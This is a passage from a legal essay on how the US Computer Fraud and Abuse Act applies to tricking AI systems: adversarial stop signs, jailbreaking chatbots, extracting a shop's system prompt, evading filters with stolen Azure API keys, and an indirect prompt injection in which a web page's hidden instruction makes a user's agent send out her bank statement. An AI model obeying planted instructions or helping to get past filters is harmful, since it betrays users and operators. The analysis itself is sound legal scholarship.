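The founder has not accessed the competitor's car in the *Van Buren* sense, because he has not entered any part of its computer. The camera also has no means of blocking access. According to Proskauer, the Ninth Circuit has held that access "without authorization" does not apply to public websites, and a camera pointed at a public street seems at least as open.

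The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* also makes it hard to interpret "access" broadly. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent used Amazon's website on behalf of customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges considered Amazon unlikely to win because the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed its computers. A person who leaves a sticker where a car will pass has a weaker connection to the car's computer than Perplexity had to Amazon's.

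So the case against the founder depends on (a)(5)(A), which doesn't require access. The prosecutor would have little trouble showing that the car contains a protected computer, but the other elements are harder to prove.

The first is a transmission. The appearance of a sign is information, and light carries it to the camera, much as radio waves carried Mitra's signals to the computer in Madison. The Act covers anyone who causes a transmission, so the founder didn't have to send anything himself. The information doesn't have to be malicious code either. Calo and colleagues cite a 2011 case in which an internet provider sent signals to customers' computers to slow their file sharing, and the court did not require the signals to be malicious.

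The founder's lawyer could reply that "information" appears in a list with programs, code and commands, all of which people send to computers. Courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. Mitra directed a transmitter at a particular system, and when the city changed the control channel, his signal changed channels too. A sign, by contrast, reflects light towards everyone who passes. If that counts as a transmission, then billboards and brake lights also transmit information. Calo and colleagues think this reading "feels like a stretch". It still wouldn't make advertisers criminals, because they don't intend to damage anyone's computer.

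Damage is the most difficult element. The prosecutor would argue that the integrity of the car's information about the road has suffered because some of it is now false. In *Mitra*, the added sounds impaired the integrity of official conversations even though the messages still got through. In *Pulte Homes*, it was enough that the company had lost some use of its systems, and a car that can't read a stop sign has lost some use of its sign reader. The argument is stronger if the false reading stays in the car's memory, as it does in some production cars.

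The defence would answer that nothing in the car is broken, because the software ran as written and the car will read the next clean sign correctly. Few people would say that mud on a sign had damaged a passing car. The Supreme Court's remark about technological harms supports this answer, though the justices were explaining a different provision.

The prosecutor has a simpler argument if the crash wrecks the car's computer. The system is then no longer available, which is clearly damage under the Act. The injured person's broken leg isn't damage, since the definition covers only data, programs, systems and information, but it could make the offence a felony.

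The choice between these arguments affects what intent the prosecutor has to prove. If a misreading counts as damage, the founder clearly intended it, because his engineer had told him what the altered sign would do. If only the wreckage counts as damage, the prosecutor must show that the founder intended to wreck the car, and the founder might say that he only wanted to embarrass a competitor.

The last element is lack of authorisation. Calo and colleagues suggest that there may be no unauthorised damage when the attacker uses a channel the owner has left open, such as a voice assistant's microphone or a car's camera. *Pulte Homes* weakens this defence, because the builder's decision to leave its phone lines open to the public didn't authorise anyone to overwhelm them. Under (a)(5)(A), the attacker must lack permission to cause damage, and no carmaker has agreed to let strangers disable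 its sign reader.

The founder therefore has a reasonable defence, but a court could convict him without departing far from the Act's wording. Calo and colleagues think a judge might well allow such a prosecution, because courts tend to read the Act more broadly when public safety is at stake.

### The shoplifter's make-up

The shoplifter's case has the same elements as the sign case. Light carries her altered appearance to the shop's camera, which is a transmission if the sign's effect on a camera is one. The shop's system is a protected computer if it connects to the internet. If a misread sign counts as damage, so does a wrong identification, which may last longer because the shop's log now lists someone who wasn't there. She intended the error, and the shop never agreed to it.

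She has the same defence as the founder, and can add that she may do what she likes with her own face, whereas the founder has no right to touch a stop sign. That difference isn't part of the offence in (a)(5)(A), though many people would think it the important one. Members of the public were entitled to telephone the builder in *Pulte Homes*, and the Sixth Circuit still let the claim about their calls go ahead. People can also mislead a car with things they own, such as a poster on their own garden fence.

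Suppose another woman wears the same make-up because she dislikes being tracked. She walks past the same cameras, pays for a pint of milk and goes home. Her make-up has exactly the same effect on the shop's computer as the shoplifter's, so if the shoplifter's caused damage, hers did too. A court that had already convicted the founder on the ground that a misreading is damage would struggle to explain why she had done nothing wrong.

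Calo and colleagues point out that physical danger doesn't reliably separate the cases that should count as hacking from those that shouldn't. Tricking a car may hurt nobody, and make-up may help someone commit a serious crime. Under the Act, danger can affect how serious an offence is and whether someone can sue, but there can be damage without danger. The $5,000 threshold wouldn't reliably protect the woman with the milk from a lawsuit either. If the shop spent that much finding out why its system had failed, it could cite *Moxie* to argue that it had suffered a loss.

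A court might also distinguish sabotage from avoiding surveillance. Sabotage makes a machine act wrongly towards other people, while avoiding surveillance withholds information about oneself. The court might base this distinction on the word "damage" by requiring that a system fail the people it serves, as the radio system failed the police in Madison. But a shop's cameras serve the shop, so the make-up would still cause damage under this test. To excuse the woman with the milk, the court would have to decide that the shop had no right to identify her, and the Act's definition of damage doesn't help with that decision.

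A narrower reading, in which a wrong answer alone is never damage, would separate the cases better. Neither woman would have broken (a)(5)(A), but the founder may have if he intended a crash that destroyed the car's computer. Under this reading, though, the Act wouldn't cover an attacker whose altered sign caused a near miss, unless the prosecutor could prove an attempt to wreck the car.

The Act also punishes failed attempts at these offences. Calo and colleagues ask whether a person who wears anti-surveillance make-up all day is attempting to attack every camera they pass, and whether someone who defaces a stop sign is attempting to attack every passing car, including those with human drivers. A court could avoid the oddest results by requiring proof that the accused had a particular kind of system in mind.

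At a 2024 discussion of the essay, Calo imagined an airport traveller whose make-up defeats a government face recognition system. He said that if tricking a system were hacking, the traveller would automatically be guilty of a misdemeanour, because some offences involving government computers don't require any further harm. *Van Buren* makes that less likely, since the traveller hasn't entered the computer. But the risk under (a)(5)(A) may be greater than Calo suggested, because damage to a federal computer used for national security can make the offence a felony even if it costs the government nothing.

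A camera sometimes controls access to a computer. Suppose a thief wears a mask to get past the face check on a stolen phone, then reads the owner's messages. The thief has bypassed a check that blocked access to the phone and has obtained information from it. This fits (a)(2)(C) even on the narrowest reading of *Van Buren*, whether the mask uses a mathematically designed pattern or is just a good likeness of the owner. A thief who fools a camera to open an office door has a better defence under that provision, because he has entered a building and perhaps not accessed a computer.

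### Would other laws be enough?

In the 2024 discussion with Calo, Cindy Cohn, then executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she would treat tricking a computer as outside the Act entirely. Calo asked whether she would defend a youth whose altered stop sign had caused a pile-up of driverless cars in San Francisco. Cohn answered that there were "other ways to make that illegal than calling it hacking".

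She has a good case on the stop sign. States commonly forbid defacing traffic signs, and these laws apply even if nobody has been hurt, whether or not the next car has a human driver. If the founder put people in danger, a prosecutor might charge him with reckless endangerment, or with a form of homicide if someone died. These offences cover what most people would object to in his conduct, without anyone having to decide whether light is a transmission.

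The shoplifter's case is even easier, because taking groceries without paying is theft regardless of her make-up. Charging the underlying crime can also work for fraud. Prosecutors treated the New Jersey man's wigs, which got him past a face recognition service, as part of an unemployment fraud. Mask laws are less useful. Some states restrict face coverings in public, but make-up may not count as one, and the shoplifter still looks like herself to everyone in the shop. A mask law broad enough to cover her make-up would probably also cover the woman with the milk.

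Other laws leave gaps. The false traffic signs in Ma and colleagues' experiments looked like street art or advertising. An attacker could put such a picture on a private wall without defacing any official sign. A law against imitation traffic signs might not apply, because the picture resembles a sign mainly to a machine. If the picture only made cars slow down, a prosecutor might struggle to prove that it put anyone in danger. A legislature could close these gaps by forbidding people to interfere deliberately with the safe operation of a vehicle. Such a law would not need to mention computers and would not cover make-up.

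Another charge doesn't guarantee a conviction either. In *Kane*, the government still had its wire fraud charges after it gave up on the CFAA, but it dropped those too in November 2013. People may disagree about whether that was a failure of the law, depending on whether they think the gamblers cheated or simply played the machine as its programmers had built it.

Cohn's answer also depends on prosecutors using the other laws instead of the CFAA. Mitra accepted that the government could have prosecuted him for broadcasting an unauthorised signal, but it used the CFAA anyway, and he received an eight-year sentence. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) describes the CFAA as one of several statutes available to federal prosecutors. A well-drafted law on road signs would give them a better charge against the founder, but it wouldn't stop them from bringing a CFAA charge against someone wearing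 make-up. For that reason, Calo and colleagues also want Congress to amend the CFAA to give prosecutors less discretion over whom to charge.

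## Is jailbreaking a chatbot hacking under US law?

Someone who types a prompt to a chatbot is using the operator's computer, normally with permission. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to argue that light is a transmission, as they might if someone fooled a car by putting a sticker on a stop sign, without ever entering the car's computer. The main question is whether a user with a valid account exceeds their authorised access, under section (a)(2)(C) of the CFAA, by getting the model to produce something it should refuse. Legal scholars disagree. The case against the user is weak when the model only writes something new that its developer forbids, and stronger when it reveals a stored secret.

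### Restrictions as gates

Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that jailbreaking can be hacking. He starts from *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. He sees the code that separates permitted from forbidden content in a generative AI system as such a gate, and compares a user who deliberately bypasses it to someone who bypasses a login screen.

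The user must also obtain information. An intruder usually copies information that already existed, such as a customer list, whereas a chatbot generates its answer when prompted. Kilovaty thinks this difference matters little, because the user has still obtained information from a protected computer.

The user must also act intentionally, and the wording of a prompt can be evidence of that. In Kilovaty's drunk driving example, the model complies only after researchers add a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate it, which nobody would type by accident. Rewording a request is weaker evidence. If a chatbot refuses to write a murder scene for a novelist, she might explain that it is fiction and try again. She means to get past the refusal, but she may think she is correcting a misunderstanding.

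Kilovaty's 2024 essay describes the offence as access without authorisation. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) describes it as access in excess of authorisation, which fits an account holder better. The distinction matters because two of the Act's provisions on damage, (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C), cover only people who had no authorisation.

His argument also depends on describing the restrictions as "hard-coded". The term fits an input filter, which is a separate program, but it fits the model's own refusals poorly, because training only makes them likely. A model could refuse a request and then answer the same request when the user sends it again, and it would be odd to say that the user had bypassed a gate by resending it.

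Orin Kerr, the law professor whose work the Court cited in *Van Buren*, thinks getting round code should be a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" rather than a "speed bump". Kilovaty also asks how good an AI system's restrictions must be to count as a real barrier, and whether anyone could understand them well enough to judge. Test results don't provide an obvious threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor. If a court regarded only Astra's refusals as a real barrier, using the same prompt could be a crime on Astra but lawful on its predecessor.

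Kilovaty suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorisation, based more on the user's state of mind and on what the model generates. He wants prosecutors to pursue only a limited set of dangerous jailbreaks, and his examples of serious cases are malicious code, deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. This is sensible as policy but hard to fit into (a)(2)(C), which covers information of any kind. In *Van Buren*, the officer's bad purpose didn't turn permitted access into a crime, so a rule that depended on what the user wanted the text for would also be hard to reconcile with that decision.

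The Act's penalties also fit jailbreaking poorly. Kilovaty points out that obtaining information worth more than $5,000 can make the offence a felony, whether or not the information is dangerous. Instructions for a weapon, perhaps pieced together from library books, may have no market price, though a customer list does. The Act's other grounds for a felony, such as obtaining information to further another crime, would cover some of the worst cases.

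### The comparison with SQL injection

Kilovaty also compares jailbreaking to SQL injection, which Kerr has called "unauthorized and illegal". Both use crafted text to make a system do something its code normally prevents, so Kilovaty thinks the law should treat them alike.

Willison (2025) notes the technical resemblance to SQL injection, but Kerr's legal reasons for his view of SQL injection apply less well to a chatbot. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* quotes two of them: SQL injection is contrary to the intended function of the web browser, and it violates norms about the proper way to get information from a server.

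Someone who types database commands into a library search box meant for authors' names is plainly misusing it. A chatbot's input box is meant for instructions in ordinary language, and many users rephrase a request when they don't like the answer. Typing a string of meaningless symbols looks more like misuse, though it gets the user the same forbidden text as presenting the request as fiction.

Jailbreaking and SQL injection also differ in what the attacker gets. An SQL injection might return every library member's borrowing records, which were already in the database and concern other people. A jailbroken chatbot that writes a post about drunk driving doesn't disclose anyone's records. Jailbreaking is much more like SQL injection if the chatbot can search a customer database and a user gets it to show other people's orders. A court could compare that database to Folder X in *Van Buren*,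 which an employee had no permission to open.

### Does a model have separate areas?

In a paper for a 2024 machine learning conference, Albert and colleagues examined how the CFAA applies to several kinds of prompt. In their easiest case, a person with no permission to use the system bypasses a password and extracts information. That person violates (a)(2)(C) even if they only wanted to help by finding flaws, because the Act requires intentional access but not intent to harm.

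The law is harder to apply to account holders. Under *Van Buren*, people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. These areas are easy to identify on an office computer, where folders have names and a manager can lock them. A chatbot consists of a text box, filters, a system prompt and a model, and the Court gave little guidance on how to divide such a system into areas.

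Albert and colleagues show why the division matters with the example of a user who gets a model to reproduce confidential data from its training. If the input box and the model are separate areas, the user has exploited access to one to reach the other, and has probably broken the Act. If they are a single area, the operator gave the user access to all of it, so the user has not crossed from one area into another.

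Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two ways of deciding whether jailbreaking a chatbot violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Some passages suggest that a person must enter a forbidden area of the computer. On this reading, users who type into the box they are allowed to use don't enter one, like a thief who stays outside the house and tricks the occupant into talking. Albert and colleagues add that deceiving people in this way seldom leads to liability under the CFAA, at least since *Van Buren*.

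Another passage refers only to obtaining information from off-limits areas, not to entering them. On this reading, the user may be guilty even if the model delivers the information to them. But the Court left open what puts an area off limits. It might require a password check, or a safety filter or even a line in the terms of service might be enough. If terms of service were enough, any jailbreak that extracted information in breach of them might count as hacking. The majority was concerned about making criminals of employees who read the news at work, which would give a court a good reason to require more than a broken contract.

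On either reading, there is another problem with treating an ordinary jailbreak as hacking. The Act defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter "information in the computer" that the person isn't entitled to obtain or alter. A new post about drunk driving wasn't in the computer until the model wrote it. A prosecutor could reply that the text was briefly in the computer before the software sent it, but that seems a weak basis for a hacking charge. Kilovaty's claim that it makes little difference whether information is stored or generated is hard to reconcile with this definition.

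Albert and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend on what a language model is. If it is just a powerful database, it may have no separate areas, which they say would widen liability. But this could as easily narrow liability. If the operator allows a user to query the whole database, the user is already in its only area. If exceeding access means entering an area that is off limits, that user could never do so.

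### A customer extracts a system prompt

Suppose the furniture shop's system prompt also lists the lowest price the shop will accept for each sofa and includes an instruction to keep these prices secret. A customer logs in to his own account, writes a message to make the model print the whole system prompt, and learns that the shop would sell him a $900 sofa for $650.

If a violation of the Act requires entering a forbidden area, the user hasn't violated (a)(2)(C). He typed in the shop's chat box and read the answer in the usual place. The shop's software combined the prices with his message and passed both to the model. He did not and could not open the file where the shop keeps its system prompt.

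If obtaining off-limits information is enough to violate the law, his defense is weaker. The price list existed before he arrived, the shop kept it in a file that customers couldn't open, and he got a copy. Unlike the post about drunk driving, the list was clearly information in the computer.

His lawyer could still argue that the list wasn't off limits. Only an instruction to the model protected it, and the shop had chosen to put the list in the same text as every customer's messages. This is more like telling a sales assistant not to mention the prices than locking the price list in a drawer. The prosecutor would have a stronger case if the shop had also run an output filter that blocked answers containing the prices, and the customer had worded his message to get past it.

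It seems better to read "access" as entering a computer or a part of one, because the majority in *Van Buren* explained it that way. But Albert and colleagues consider the other reading plausible, so the customer couldn't be sure of winning. He might also be sued under other laws.

### Getting in with stolen keys

A court wouldn't need to decide what the areas of a chatbot are if the customer had used somebody else's login. Microsoft's lawsuit over its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to approved customers, concerns this kind of access. A customer's software can identify itself to the service with an API key, a random string of 52 characters that works like a password.

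In July 2024 Microsoft found that people were using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, then built a program for requesting images and a relay server that passed the requests to Microsoft with the stolen keys attached. Microsoft says the defendants produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

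The scheme combined breaking in with something close to jailbreaking. According to the complaint, the defendants' program tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts to make them safer. It also reported when a filter rejected a prompt, which helped the defendants find ways past the filters.

Microsoft made separate legal arguments about the login and the evasion of the filters. In its CFAA claim, it emphasised the login, arguing that its computers aren't open to everyone, that customers have to identify themselves, and that the defendants got in without authorisation. It raised the evasion of the filters under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting round the technical protection on copyrighted works, and argued that the copyrighted work was its own software.

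Three of the defendants apparently made no images that broke Microsoft's rules, but the company included them in the CFAA claim. If the allegations are true, using a stolen key was enough for that claim. This doesn't show that Microsoft thinks a paying customer may lawfully jailbreak a model, because it had a straightforward argument about the keys and little need for a difficult one about the filters.

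In December 2024, Microsoft filed the suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten people it couldn't yet name. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let the company seize a website used in the scheme. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also reports that the company was preparing to refer people to the police in the United States and abroad. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case.

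The suit doesn't seem to have gone much further. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cybercrime cases that runs to June 2026, mentions the court-ordered seizure but no judgment or arrests. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned any arrests or sentences in this one. The court's early orders were temporary and provide little guidance on how it would treat a jailbreak by someone with a valid key.

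### Why a leak is rarely damage

A prosecutor who couldn't prove that a user exceeded their access might use (a)(5)(A), which covers causing damage by sending something to a computer. Transmission is much easier to prove here than in the stop sign case because a prompt is text that a user sends to a computer. Albert and colleagues cite a 2023 decision in Georgia in which the court described what the provision covers as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something".

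Damage is again the main obstacle, because the Act's definition covers integrity and availability but not confidentiality. Albert and colleagues cite a series of decisions holding that copying or disclosing information is not damage in itself. In one, an employee of a recruitment agency copied confidential information before he left. The court held that damage to integrity required some loss of the data's completeness or usability, and that copying had caused none.

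The furniture shop's price list is just as complete and usable after the customer reads it. He may cost the shop a lot of money, but he almost certainly hasn't damaged its system in the sense the Act requires.

Albert and colleagues suggest that the cost of responding to a leak might satisfy (a)(5)(C) if the attacker had no authorisation. But that provision requires damage as well as loss, so the cost alone shouldn't be enough. The customer also had permission to use the chatbot.

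A jailbreak usually leaves the model unchanged, so the next customer gets the same chatbot as before. Albert and colleagues think damage is more plausible when a prompt affects other people, for example by stopping the service or making the model give them false or biased answers. Even a short interruption could count as damage under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Pulte Homes*.

Suppose the shop's chatbot keeps one memory for all its conversations, and a customer plants a false statement in it that every sofa has sold out. The chatbot then turns away other customers until somebody clears the memory. This is a stronger case of damage than a car's brief misreading of a sign, because the shop has lost the use of its sales assistant and the false information persists in its system. If the chatbot keeps a separate memory for each customer, only the person who planted the statement gets the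 wrong answer, and it is hard to see what he has damaged.

The prosecutor would still have to prove that the customer intended the damage and that his prompt caused it. Albert and colleagues point out that models sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't foresee. An operator whose chatbot starts giving strange answers may struggle to prove that one user's message caused them.

### OpenAI's accusation against The New York Times

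In February 2024 OpenAI asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. Albert and colleagues recount that OpenAI told the court the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use.

OpenAI made this accusation while defending itself against the copyright suit, so the court could rule on the company's request without deciding whether the Times had broken the CFAA. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reports that the judge let claims of copyright infringement and trademark dilution proceed and dismissed others, for unfair competition and under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and none of these claims was about hacking.

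The courts have since had other questions to consider, including whether training AI on books and news articles was lawful. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft, which the Times had also sued, asked a Manhattan federal court in September 2026 to rule that it was.

OpenAI would have had trouble turning its hacking accusation against the Times into a CFAA claim. Its terms of use don't help much, because breaking a contract may not be enough to violate the statute. The Times was also trying to show that ChatGPT could reproduce Times articles, so OpenAI would have had to argue that the newspaper wasn't entitled to obtain text it had published itself. Albert and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that AI companies may describe carefully worded prompts as hacking, which could worry people with less money for lawyers than the Times.

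### The free speech defence

A user charged with hacking for typing an English sentence might argue that the First Amendment protects the sentence as speech. Courts have held that the amendment protects even computer source code, and Albert and colleagues think courts may be more sympathetic to ordinary English. A judge who thought a broad reading of the CFAA would punish protected speech could adopt a narrower one to avoid the conflict.

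The government would probably have to show that applying the Act to the prompt was narrowly tailored to an important purpose. Albert and colleagues doubt that the government could show this in an (a)(5)(A) case about a plain English instruction to a chatbot.

The closest case they found concerned a talk that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to give at Def Con in 2008 on how to ride Boston's subway for free. The transit authority argued that the talk would break (a)(5)(A) by transmitting information that could damage its computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented the students, replied that this reading conflicted with the First Amendment. At a hearing, the judge suggested that "information" in the Act had a technical meaning, similar to "program" and "code". The case then settled, so he never explained this view in a written opinion.

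The students' case is of limited help to a jailbreaker because the students planned to speak to an audience, who could decide how to use the information. A user sends a prompt to a computer to make it do something, which is much more like giving a command. Courts allow more restrictions on computer code than on other speech because code has practical effects, and a prosecutor could argue that prompts do too. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, has also distinguished advice that people can consider from instructions they are meant to follow mechanically, which may get no protection.

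A jailbreak written as a story is more expressive than a string of symbols, but the user sends both for the same practical purpose. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that free speech challenges to the CFAA and similar laws have not been very successful.

The First Amendment defence is also less useful under (a)(2)(C), where the user needs it most. An ordinary jailbreak should already fall outside (a)(5)(A), because it causes no damage. Under (a)(2)(C), the prosecutor would argue that the crime was obtaining off-limits information, whether or not the user did so with words. The First Amendment is unlikely to protect a caller who talks a bank clerk into revealing another customer's balance, even though the caller uses only words.

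## Who is the hacker when the instruction is hidden in a web page?

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot types the prompt himself, so the act is clearly his. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions on his own web page and waits for an AI to read them. Suppose he publishes a page about growing turnips, with a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to find its user's latest bank statement and send it to him. Maya asks her agent to summarize the page, and the agent sends him her statement. She had given it permission to read her email and contact other websites, so her settings allowed every step. The attacker never guessed a password or connected to her computer.

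Thej Khanna's essay in the Cornell Policy Review mentions hidden text that security researchers have documented, including full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and commands to delete backups. This text suggests that people are trying to make agents follow hidden instructions, but it doesn't show that any agent has.

### Who accesses, transmits, intends and loses?

The CFAA's main access offence, (a)(2)(C), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission, or exceeds the permission they have, and so obtains information. In Maya's case, no single party clearly does all of this.

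| | The page's author | Maya | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accesses the inbox | Only through the agent, if at all | Yes, with permission | Opens it, but isn't a legal person |
| Transmits the instruction | Publishes it | Unknowingly has the agent fetch it | Copies it into the model's prompt |
| Intends the theft | Yes | No | Has no intent that the Act recognises |
| Loses something | No | Yes | No |

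This is why Albert and colleagues find liability harder to establish here than for direct injection, where one person types the prompt and means it to work. In an indirect attack, they write, an innocent third party gains access unintentionally. Here that third party is Maya, and the author, who has the intent, has no obvious access. They think this limits liability under (a)(2)(C) and makes it much less likely under (a)(5)(B) and (C), which also require intentional access.

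### The user as an unwitting tool

Albert and colleagues also describe a way around the problem. In their example, an attacker plants malicious prompts in a dataset, knowing that a developer will train a model on it. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker accesses the model on purpose, and that the innocent person who delivers the prompts is only a "tool or conduit". Albert and colleagues call this theory novel and aren't sure a court would accept it.

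The idea may be new for the CFAA, but it is old elsewhere in criminal law. If a man tells a hotel porter that a stranger's suitcase is his own, and the porter carries it to the man's taxi, the man is the thief. A general federal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if he or another person had done it directly. A prosecutor could argue that the author had no permission to open Maya's inbox and caused her agent to open it for him.

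The defence would argue that Maya's agent opened Maya's inbox, which is not a crime. The case would then depend on whose permission matters, and the suitcase example suggests that it is the permission of the instruction's author. The porter may be allowed to handle every bag in the hotel, but that doesn't give the man any right to the suitcase.

### A gap in the Act?

Khanna, who was an undergraduate when he wrote the essay, argues that the Act leaves a gap. Under *Van Buren*, a person breaks (a)(2) by getting past a closed gate. The attacker only writes on his own page, so he passes no gate, and the agent has the right credentials for every gate it passes. Khanna sees the same gap in (a)(4), which would otherwise fit the $5,000 payment because it covers access that is intended to defraud and obtains something of value.

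Khanna's argument is right about the web page but less convincing about the inbox. The person who hid the instruction wasn't allowed into the inbox, yet he obtained something from it. The unwitting-tool theory addresses whether he accessed the inbox through the agent, but Khanna doesn't consider that theory.

He proposes that Congress amend the definition of "exceeds authorized access" to include cases where someone compels an authorised system to act outside its user's "sanctioned objectives". He also wants companies that deploy agents to owe their users a duty of care. The amendment would establish that the agent exceeded its authorized access, but (a)(2)(C) would still apply only to a person who intentionally accesses a computer, so a court would have to decide whether the person who wrote the hidden instruction had done so.

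The wording could also be too broad. If a shop praises an expensive lamp so effectively on its web page that Maya's agent buys it instead of the cheap one she wanted, the agent has acted outside her objectives. An amendment aimed at people who knowingly cause someone else's software to obtain information they aren't entitled to would cover the turnip page's author but not the lamp shop.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

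The closest ruling, from the Ninth Circuit, concerns a shopping agent that nobody had hijacked. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

In 2025 the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes how the agent works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon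 could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself as an AI agent, but Perplexity chose not to make it do so.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the case. She had described the decision as a close call, but found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Amazon had also spent well over $5,000, including staff time on tools to block Comet.

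Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA because it kept causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the injunction on March 17, before it took effect.

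On August 4 a three-judge panel cancelled it. Smith wrote that access means entering a computer system or part of one, as in *Van Buren*, and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The customer's browser requested each page, and the customer's computer sent screenshots to Perplexity.

The panel then asked whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges decided that it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, with the tool's help. Perplexity didn't enter them just by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter, because the court there had assumed access without discussing it.

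Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, customers who asked the Assistant to shop for them might be guilty of helping it, and the panel doubted that Congress would have wanted that.

The ruling concerns only whether, on the evidence so far, Amazon was likely to win. The panel didn't decide whether other facts might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that amounted to entry, or whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws. Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers.

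Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18. It argued that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). A software industry association supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

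Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. New evidence about how the system works could matter a great deal, because the panel's reasoning depended on which computers had communicated with which.

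### What the ruling implies for a hijacked agent

The panel didn't consider prompt injection, so applying its reasoning to Maya's agent is a matter of inference, and both sides could use it.

The lawyer for the turnip page's author would point out that Perplexity built the Assistant, received its screenshots and sent it instructions for navigating the site, all without accessing Amazon's computers. The page's author wrote one sentence and had never heard of Maya. If an agent's user is always the person who accesses the computer, then Maya accessed her own inbox with her own permission, and nobody broke (a)(2)(C).

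The prosecutor would start from the finding that an agent is a tool, because a court then has to ask who was using it. The customers in Amazon's case had asked the Assistant to shop, but Maya asked only for a summary of a page about turnips. The page's author was the only person who asked for her bank statement, so the agent was arguably his tool for that one act. One of the panel's main worries was making criminals of ordinary users, and treating the author as the person who accessed Maya's inbox wouldn't do that.

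The prosecutor's reading seems better because it attributes each act to the person who asked for it. The rule of lenity would still favour the author, though, and a judge might hesitate to say that he controlled an agent that could have ignored his instruction. The best current models ignore nearly all such instructions in their developers' tests. But an instruction that rarely works can still gain access when it does, just as a burglar whose key opens only one door in 500 has still entered that house.

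California's law may suit the case better than the CFAA. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". Amazon's claim under that law failed too, because the panel thought the customer was responsible for the access. But in Maya's case the author caused the part of the access she objects to, and the prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the author entered anything himself.

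### Causing damage without access

A prosecutor can avoid the question of access altogether by relying on (a)(5)(A), which covers intentional damage caused by a transmission.

Albert and colleagues note that the innocent user is arguably the one who transmits the hidden text, which they consider a reason to limit liability. But the Act covers a person who *causes* a transmission, and whoever hid the text wrote it so that agents would fetch it. They also cite a 2001 decision that a company had knowingly caused a transmission by placing a cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a visitor's computer. Like the hidden text, a cookie reaches the computer only after the visitor's browser requests something.

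The author has a better argument from the case about the Boston subway talk, where the judge doubted that publishing information to an audience was a transmission in the Act's sense. A web page is also published to anyone who visits. But the hidden line was meant for software, and Maya couldn't see it. The prosecutor would have less trouble with an attack like EchoLeak, in which the attacker emails the instruction to a particular victim.

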